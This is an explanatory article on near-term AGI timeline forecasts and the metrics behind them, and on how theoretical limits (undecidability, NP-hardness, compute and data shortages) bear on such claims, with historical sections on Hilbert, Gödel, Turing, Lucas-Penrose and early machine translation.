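# How near-term AGI timeline claims are tested against theoretical limits on computation and data

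## Near-term AGI claims and the limits they are tested against

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most or all of the cognitive work humans do. A timeline claim states that AGI, or a defined step towards it, will arrive by a given date, or with a given probability by that date. As of late 2026, the forecast dates range from early 2027 to the middle of the century, and the definitions vary about as much.

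Critics often answer a timeline claim by citing a limit, meaning a result or estimate that implies something cannot happen at all, or cannot happen with the resources that will exist by the claimed date. This practice is older than electronic computers. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that David Hilbert's plan for mathematics could not succeed as he had stated it, and later critics made similar arguments against machine translation and early neural networks. Today's objections concern the difficulty of learning and the supply of text, chips and electricity. Some such limits have settled the matter, while others turned out to apply to a slightly different problem from the one engineers were working on.

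### What the forecasts are about

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicts AGI by early 2027, one of the earliest dates, and sets one of the most demanding targets. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, quotes Anthropic's definition of AGI as a system that is more skilled than the most capable humans, works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and can be run by its owner as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*; in December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on scoring such forecasts, asks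 how anyone will be able to judge whether this prediction was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, first defines AGI. According to Lee, its definition requires a system to outperform a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median year for AGI under that definition is 2050.

The institute ran that survey in April and May, so the answers predate the evidence that changed other forecasters' estimates in the autumn. There is also some reason to expect this kind of panel to predict dates that are too late, although the record is short for judging a forecast for 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting) had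 underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

Several groups forecast the automation of AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI. Their reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Fortune (2026) adds that such a system could set its own research questions. By its own measurements, OpenAI has already reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The March 2028 date is OpenAI's target for its own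 work, and the company attaches no probability to it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives probabilities and uses three milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put his median for this milestone in mid-2028. The second milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI that the company would choose, with no human researchers, over the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to AGI in the ordinary sense.

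In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The new date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption could fail, since OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks that summer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi agrees with moving the forecasts earlier but thinks the update is too large, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

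### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts rely on one of two measures. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the better known one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, so the researchers could fit a curve of each model's success rate against human completion time. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes or a day.

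Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this measure to forecast that AI systems in 2027 could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, if the current trend holds. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. The horizon had been doubling every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every four months, the horizon reaches 96 hours, or more than two 40-hour weeks, in February 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it reaches that length in November 2027, so the claim does not depend on the recent acceleration, though it does depend considerably on the 12-hour estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three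 and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the faster rate. From 5.3 hours, the faster trend reaches 96 hours in mid-2027 and the slower one in mid-2028. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the test contains few very long tasks, the human times for those are often guesses, and the best models now pass nearly everything else.

METR soon reached the same ceiling when it credited Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a revised assessment for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities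 are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

A benchmark horizon may not carry over to ordinary work. Even a 50% horizon of weeks would mean failure on half of tasks that long, and OpenAI's figures for its researchers' tasks are a good deal lower than METR's. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), a follow-up from November, estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. On that work the 50% horizon is a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. But OpenAI's estimated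 success rates had risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that a 16-hour benchmark horizon means 16 hours of real research, but it is weaker evidence about how long the horizon will be in 2028.

Even with a perfect measurement of time horizons, forecasters would still need to know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows this, or whether any finite horizon does.

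### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second measure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability together, so Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index can therefore still distinguish between models after any single benchmark saturates, provided that harder ones keep appearing.

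A score on the index does not translate into hours or jobs. The index ranks models well enough, but claims about the speed of progress assume that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability, and they need not be. The top-ranked models also fall short of a competent colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that led the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

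The November shift in the AI Futures forecasts rests largely on a variant of this index. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, the probability of that outcome was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending recent progress in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, while extending employees' own reports of their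 productivity gives mid-2028.

This support is weaker than the forecast's confidence suggests. The ratio of 1.9 compares two slopes on a scale whose units are a convention. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, METR's researchers did see that evidence, and they had no obvious motive to flatter the company.

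### Three kinds of limit

Objections to timeline claims fall into three groups, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

An impossibility result shows that no method can accomplish a task with a particular set of tools. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, however long they try. The Greeks knew how to do it with a ruler that had two marks on it.

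A problem is intractable when a method for solving it exists but takes too long. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 60 towns. He could list every possible trip and pick the shortest, but there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ of them. Cleverer methods avoid most of that work, but the worst-case time for every known method that guarantees the shortest trip still grows very rapidly with the number of towns.

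In a shortage, a developer could build the system, but the data, chips or power will not be available in time. Anthropic describes such a case in *When AI builds itself*, where chip fabrication, power grid expansion or the bandwidth between machines holds back progress. The company considers a stall unlikely. It also raises the concern that more computing power and data may not produce good research judgment, which may need a new architecture. Counting chips cannot settle this conjecture because it is about methods rather than supply.

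### P, NP and reduction

Whether a problem is intractable depends on how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. If a method needs n² steps for an input of size n, an input of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. If the method needs 2ⁿ steps, the same input takes about 40 trillion years. A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle, but no method solves it in time that grows only polynomially (as n, n², n³ and so on).

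P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem is in NP when it asks whether there is a round trip through all the cities of at most 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most experts believe they differ.

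Theorists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a fast recipe that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. Let A be the question of whether a round trip can visit every town on a map once using only the roads shown. Let B be the salesman's question of whether a round trip through every town can stay within a given distance budget. The recipe assigns distance 1 to each pair of towns with a direct road and distance 2 to every other pair, and sets the budget equal to the number of towns. A round trip through n towns has n legs, so it stays within the budget only if every leg has length 1 and therefore follows a road. Anyone with a fast method for B therefore has a fast method for A.

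Richard Karp showed in 1972 that every problem in NP reduces to a certain problem, A. If A reduces to another problem, B, then every problem in NP reduces to B as well. B is then NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and so intractable if P differs from NP. Reducing B to A instead would not show that B is hard. Someone who wants to prove that building AGI is intractable must therefore state it as a precise problem and then reduce a known hard problem to it. Critics can accept such a proof and still deny that the precise problem is the one AI companies face.

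NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. If P differs from NP, no fast method can solve every instance correctly, but this doesn't establish how often hard instances occur. By 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues had found a provably shortest tour through 85,900 points taken from a chip layout. Nicos Christofides published an approximation method in 1976 that runs in polynomial time. If a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the method returns a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one.

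### Counting the cost of training

Shortages call for arithmetic instead of proofs. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers; FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its developer spends on training it. For language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

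C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the network that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

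Training a model takes about C = 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish in 17 days. Making both the model and the data ten times larger would require a hundred times as much computation, and the same chips would need almost five years. A shortage of text limits D, while a shortage of chips or electricity limits C. The formula covers the basic training run of a standard network. It excludes the extra computation needed to handle very long inputs and, in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, the computation needed to generate those attempts.

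### Five questions for any limit

How much a limit counts against a particular timeline claim depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the limit concern the target as defined? OpenAI's supervised researcher and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are such different systems that an objection to one may not touch the other.
2. Does it hold for the actual problem, or only for the worst case? The salesman's problem is NP-hard, and logistics firms plan routes every day.
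3. Does it rule out a good-enough solution? A company would switch to an automated researcher that beat its staff, however far from perfect it was.
4. When would it bind, in numbers? If text runs out in 2032, that is no objection to a forecast for 2028, though it may be a serious one to a forecast for 2040.
5. Is there a way round it? Wantzel's theorem does not apply to a marked ruler, and a developer who is short of text may be able to use other data, or to get more out of each token.

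## Hilbert's programme and the theorems of Gödel and Turing

David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, expected every mathematical question to have an answer that mathematicians could find, and he proposed a programme to ensure it. Between 1930 and 1936, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that the central parts of the programme could not work. Critics of AI have tried ever since to use the same theorems to argue that thinking machines are impossible, with much less success.

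### What Hilbert expected

In a lecture to the Paris congress of mathematicians in 1900, published in English as *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1902), Hilbert set out the general conviction that every mathematical problem can be settled. In mathematics, he said, "there is no ignorabimus". The Latin word means "we shall not know", and the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had made it a slogan in 1872 for questions about nature that he thought science would never answer. Hilbert counted a proof that a problem has no solution as a way of settling it, and he admitted that nobody had proved that every problem can be settled.

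In the 1920s Hilbert turned this conviction into a programme. Bertrand Russell and others had found contradictions in set theory, and Hilbert wanted to show that mathematics was safe from them. He proposed to write all of mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and rules, so that checking a proof would only require comparing strings of symbols. He then wanted a proof that the system is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its negation. This proof had to be "finitary", which meant that it could use concrete objects such as rows of strokes but could not assume any completed infinity. As Zach (2026) explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, the strategy was to remove the infinite from formal proofs altogether.

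By 1928 Hilbert thought his programme was nearly finished. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he told a congress in Bologna that his colleagues Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory, and that only one elementary theorem was still needed to do the same for analysis, the theory behind calculus.

The same year, Hilbert and Ackermann asked in their logic textbook for a mechanical procedure that would decide, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and a valid formula is true whatever its symbols stand for. "If somebody is admired by everybody, then everybody admires somebody" is valid, but the reverse is not. This *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, mattered because a mathematician who fails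 to find a proof cannot tell whether none exists or he missed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann had imagined in 1921 that such a procedure would let mathematicians delegate their proofs to "mathematical laborers".

Several prominent mathematicians doubted that the procedure existed. Hermann Weyl and G. H. Hardy were rather glad to think it did not, since a mechanical rule for everything would have trivialised their subject, but their preference was not an argument against its existence. Von Neumann shared their doubts and conceded that he had no idea how anyone would prove them right.

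On 8 September 1930 Hilbert, who was retiring, gave a speech in his home city of Königsberg and then read its ending on the radio: "We must know, we will know." Gödel, then 24, had announced his first incompleteness theorem the day before at a round-table discussion in the same city, as Smith recounts in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He assigned a number to every symbol, which let him give each formula or proof, as a string of symbols, a single code number, much as a computer stores text as a string of digits. Arithmetic can then express the relation "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y", just as it can express "x is divisible by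 y". Gödel used this relation to build a sentence, G, that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G.

Suppose the system proves G. That proof has a code number, and the system can confirm by calculation that the number codes a proof of G, so it also proves the negation of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it does not prove G. G is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G, so G is true. The system cannot prove the negation of G either, provided that it proves only true statements. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable but leaves the system incomplete, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

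The second theorem comes from carrying out part of this reasoning inside the system. The argument that a consistent system cannot prove G is elementary enough for the system to prove "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G.

The first theorem ended the hope that one fixed set of axioms would settle every mathematical question. The second ruled out proving a system's consistency by methods that the system itself can express. In 1931 Gödel left open whether some finitary method might lie outside the system, but by about 1934 almost everyone had concluded that none of the finitary methods in use did. Von Neumann had meanwhile found a counterexample to the procedure in Ackermann's proof, which Hilbert had relied on in Bologna, so that proof did not work.

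### Turing's halting argument

Gödel's theorems appeared to leave the decision problem open. Even if a system cannot prove or disprove every statement, there might still have been a procedure for determining which statements the system can prove.

To show that no mechanical procedure could solve the Entscheidungsproblem, Turing first had to define a mechanical procedure. The machine that Turing (1936) describes in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. It scans one square at each step. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing argued that these operations cover everything a person does when calculating by rule. Because this is a claim about what "procedure" means,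 nobody can prove it in the ordinary way, but nobody has found a counterexample. He also showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a whole number, so that a machine can take another machine's description, or its own, as input.

Turing asked whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever. Textbooks now use a simpler variant, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program does not settle this, since one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. For example, a program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops.

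The proof that no program solves the halting problem takes five steps:

1. Suppose that a program H solves it. Given the text of any program and any input, H correctly answers "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D asks H what p does when its input is p's own text.
3. If H answers "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
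4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops for ever. If H answers that D runs for ever, D stops.
5. H is wrong in both cases, so it does not solve the halting problem after all.

Turing then extended the result to logic by showing how to write a formula that describes a machine's rules and its starting tape. In the modern version, this formula is valid exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that decided validity would therefore also decide halting, so no such procedure exists. Church had reached the same conclusion by a different route a few months earlier. Hilbert's tenth problem, from the Paris lecture, also turned out to be undecidable. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

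Church and Turing thus proved that the mechanical procedure, the third of Hilbert's expectations, cannot exist. His 1900 claim that every mathematical problem can be settled still stands in its careful form, because that form counts a proof of impossibility as a settlement, and the decision problem now has such a proof.

### What survived

The theorems concern a single procedure for all of mathematics, and they left much room for procedures that handle parts of it. Logicians had found several for restricted kinds of formula before 1936. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave one for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which can express statements such as "every number is either even or odd". Alfred Tarski found one for the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which also covers school geometry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing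 thought that many smaller decision problems, often solvable, had replaced the one great unsolvable problem.

Even a decidable theory may have no fast decision procedure. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c, any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs at least about 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some statements of length n. Software engineers still use such procedures every day to check programs, because most statements that come up in practice are much easier than the worst ones.

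Automated proof also remained possible. Gödel had shown in his doctoral thesis of 1929 that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof, so a program that lists all possible proofs one by one will eventually find it. If the formula is not valid, the program may search for ever. The theorems therefore removed the guarantee that a program can tell when a formula is not valid, but a mathematician looking for proofs can often do without that guarantee. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that people had failed to prove for about 60 years.

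In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a weaker form of the consistency proof that Hilbert had sought. He proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but he used a principle that ordinary arithmetic cannot justify, a kind of induction along an ordering that extends beyond the whole numbers. Zach describes this as letting the infinite back in "through a back door". The proof could not give Hilbert the absolute security he wanted.

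### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the human mind is not a machine. Any machine that does arithmetic corresponds to some formal system. If the system is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove, but a human who understands Gödel's argument can see that the sentence is true. Since this holds for every machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

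The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later version he supposes that mathematicians rely on some algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning it yields only truths. They would then know that the algorithm's Gödel sentence is true. The algorithm cannot establish this, so they cannot be relying on it alone. Penrose concluded that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he suggested looking for it in quantum gravity.

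The weak point is the claim that a human can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that the system is consistent, as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. This may be reasonable for a small, well-studied system, but it would be extremely hard to know for a system that could reproduce everything a human mathematician can do. Nor do we know that humans are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic that turned out to contain a contradiction, and Hilbert endorsed a faulty consistency proof at an international congress.

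Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are lapses, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. This is a fair description of people, but a programmer can also write a machine that makes mistakes, notices some of them and withdraws them. Gödel's theorem does not prevent such a machine from stating that G is true, because its statements over time need not form a consistent system.

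The theorem also applies to humans if some formal description fits them. C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would infer that he is less intelligent than his readers. Claiming that no formal description fits a human mathematician assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. In 1951, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that humans can never solve. He favoured the former but did not claim to have proved it.

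Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would matter little for AGI, because almost none of the cognitive work humans do involves judging the Gödel sentence of one's own reasoning. Penrose's non-computable physics would be a serious obstacle if ordinary thinking depended on it, but that dependence is a hypothesis about the brain, and Gödel's theorem provides no evidence for it.

Researchers who collect impossibility results about AI mostly read these theorems as making a powerful system harder to verify, without affecting whether anyone can build it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies Gödel's and Turing's results as limits on deduction and concludes that they rule out complete guarantees of an AI system's security. The survey assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable.

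### Landgrebe and Smith

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but on other grounds. As Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that the brain is a complex system, in which behaviour depends on a long history and averages over past data are a poor guide to the future. They hold that mathematics cannot predict such systems accurately. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a predictive model of it, so they conclude that no one can engineer AGI.

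Landgrebe and Smith write that they mean impossibility in the strict sense, and they give the halting problem as an example. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that they offer no proof of that kind. Their evidence is that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model complex systems, which does not show that none could. When they consider new mathematics, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution impossible. They also liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Hilbert used that example in 1900 for a question settled by a proof of impossibility, but that proof rests on the conservation of energy, and AGI violates no comparable law.

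Rapaport also rejects the demand for an emulation. Landgrebe and Smith call inexact predictions "insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace humans in complex tasks, but humans make inexact predictions all the time. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody can prove that it will never crash. An AGI would only have to perform within the human range, and its developers would not need to copy how any particular brain does it.

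The book's nearest thing to a mathematical argument is its claim that any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this to suggest that the modelling problem is in NP, which looks like a misreading, since growing error is different from growing running time. The book's claim is true of many systems, including the weather. It would count against a program meant to predict what one person will say next month, but a program doesn't need to make that prediction to hold a sensible conversation of its own.

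Landgrebe and Smith made the testable claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT came out within months of their book, and Rapaport thought it could arguably already respond this way, though without understanding. His view that language models only appear to reason has become harder to maintain because they have since produced new mathematics.

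### Why undecidability gives no date

Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, and this will hold for any computer that anyone builds. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to prefer a forecast of AGI in 2027 to a forecast of AGI in 2050. If it ruled out AGI, both forecasts would be wrong, but it does not rule out AGI. An argument about dates needs a quantity that changes over time, such as the supply of chips or the cost of a computation.

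Setting a deadline also removes the undecidability, so the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. No program can tell in every case whether another program will ever halt, but anyone can find out whether it halts within a billion steps by running it for that long. Similarly, a computer can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols by trying every string up to that length, although the search would take longer than the universe will last.

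In a letter to von Neumann in March 1956, Gödel asked how quickly the best possible machine could determine whether a formula has a proof of length n. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could entirely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the Entscheidungsproblem is undecidable. Most experts now believe that no method is that fast in every case, because such a method would imply that P equals NP.

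## Machine translation and Bar-Hillel's argument against it

In January 1954 a computer in New York translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, and the linguist in charge forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The forecast covered only translation, a small part of what AGI would have to do. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that such translation was out of reach because a translator needs knowledge of the world that nobody could give a machine. The forecast was wrong by decades, and Bar-Hillel's argument eventually proved wrong too.

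### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project at Georgetown University together with IBM. The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules, according to IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954). Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". About a dozen were on general subjects, and newspapers preferred to quote those.

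The rules used code numbers in the dictionary. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for "coal" or "angle". The dictionary listed both translations with the code 121, which made the program check the next entry, in this case the word's ending. The ending *-a* had the code 222, which selected the second translation, "angle". Other rules reversed the order of two words or left a word out.

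In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed the program and found that many of its codes suited only the demonstration sentences. One Russian verb can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the preceding word. The name Vladimir had the code for "appears" because the only sentence where it came before that verb was "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The Russian for "Vladimir is an important factor" would therefore have come out as "Vladimir appears an important factor". The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and no word had more than two translations. A larger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences of the same pattern, but the general sentences gave no similar basis for expansion.

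Dostert said nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. He thought about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature. Newspapers were less careful, and the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate all languages within a few years. Readers came away thinking translation was nearly solved. Researchers made similar forecasts about chess and mathematics later in the decade.

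### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel had worked in machine translation himself. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave him the field's first research post, and part of his job was to convene its first conference. Dostert attended the conference as a sceptic but left planning his demonstration.

By 1960 Bar-Hillel thought the field was wrong to pursue fully automatic, high-quality translation. "Fully automatic" meant that no human edited the text before or after the machine translated it, and "high quality" meant work comparable to a qualified human translator's. He thought machines could offer either but not both, and he wanted researchers to settle for a machine with a human editor.

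In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool (*stylo* in French) or an enclosure for small children (*parc*), so a translator working into French has to choose. Any competent reader chooses the enclosure without noticing the alternative, because a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, although the story never mentions these sizes.

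Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who already know a lot about boxes and pens. A machine could process the whole paragraph, or the whole book, and still lack the relevant fact. Noting which words occur together would not help either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that used only that information would translate "pen" the same way in both.

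His colleagues usually replied that the machine should be given the knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He also argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

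The argument has four steps:

1. A high-quality translation gets sentences like this one right.
2. Getting them right takes knowledge of the world that the text does not contain.
3. Nobody can supply a machine with that knowledge.
4. Fully automatic high-quality translation is therefore not feasible.

Bar-Hillel's argument depends on a premise and is not a theorem. Turing defined a class of programs and derived a contradiction in his proof about the halting problem, but Bar-Hillel did neither. The third step is a judgment about engineering, and his claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning was based only on what he himself could imagine.

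The infinite number of facts does little to support the third step. A pocket calculator can confirm that eight is less than nine, ten or any larger number without storing a list of the answers. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might be capable of such inferences, which left only his observation that nobody knew how to build one. That was true in 1960 and was good evidence about the next few years, but it was much weaker evidence about what anyone would ever be able to do.

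The first step also has a difficulty. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. He held that a machine would need a human editor as long as they occurred sometimes. But qualified translators make mistakes too, so a machine that failed only on rare sentences could still be as good as they are.

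### The ALPAC report

The US agencies that funded most of the research wanted to know what it was producing. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), became the most famous document in the history of machine translation.

The committee mostly relied on measurements and costs. In its chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation*, it found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, "and none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Dostert's university had tried to produce useful output in 1962 and had needed human editors. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations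 of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

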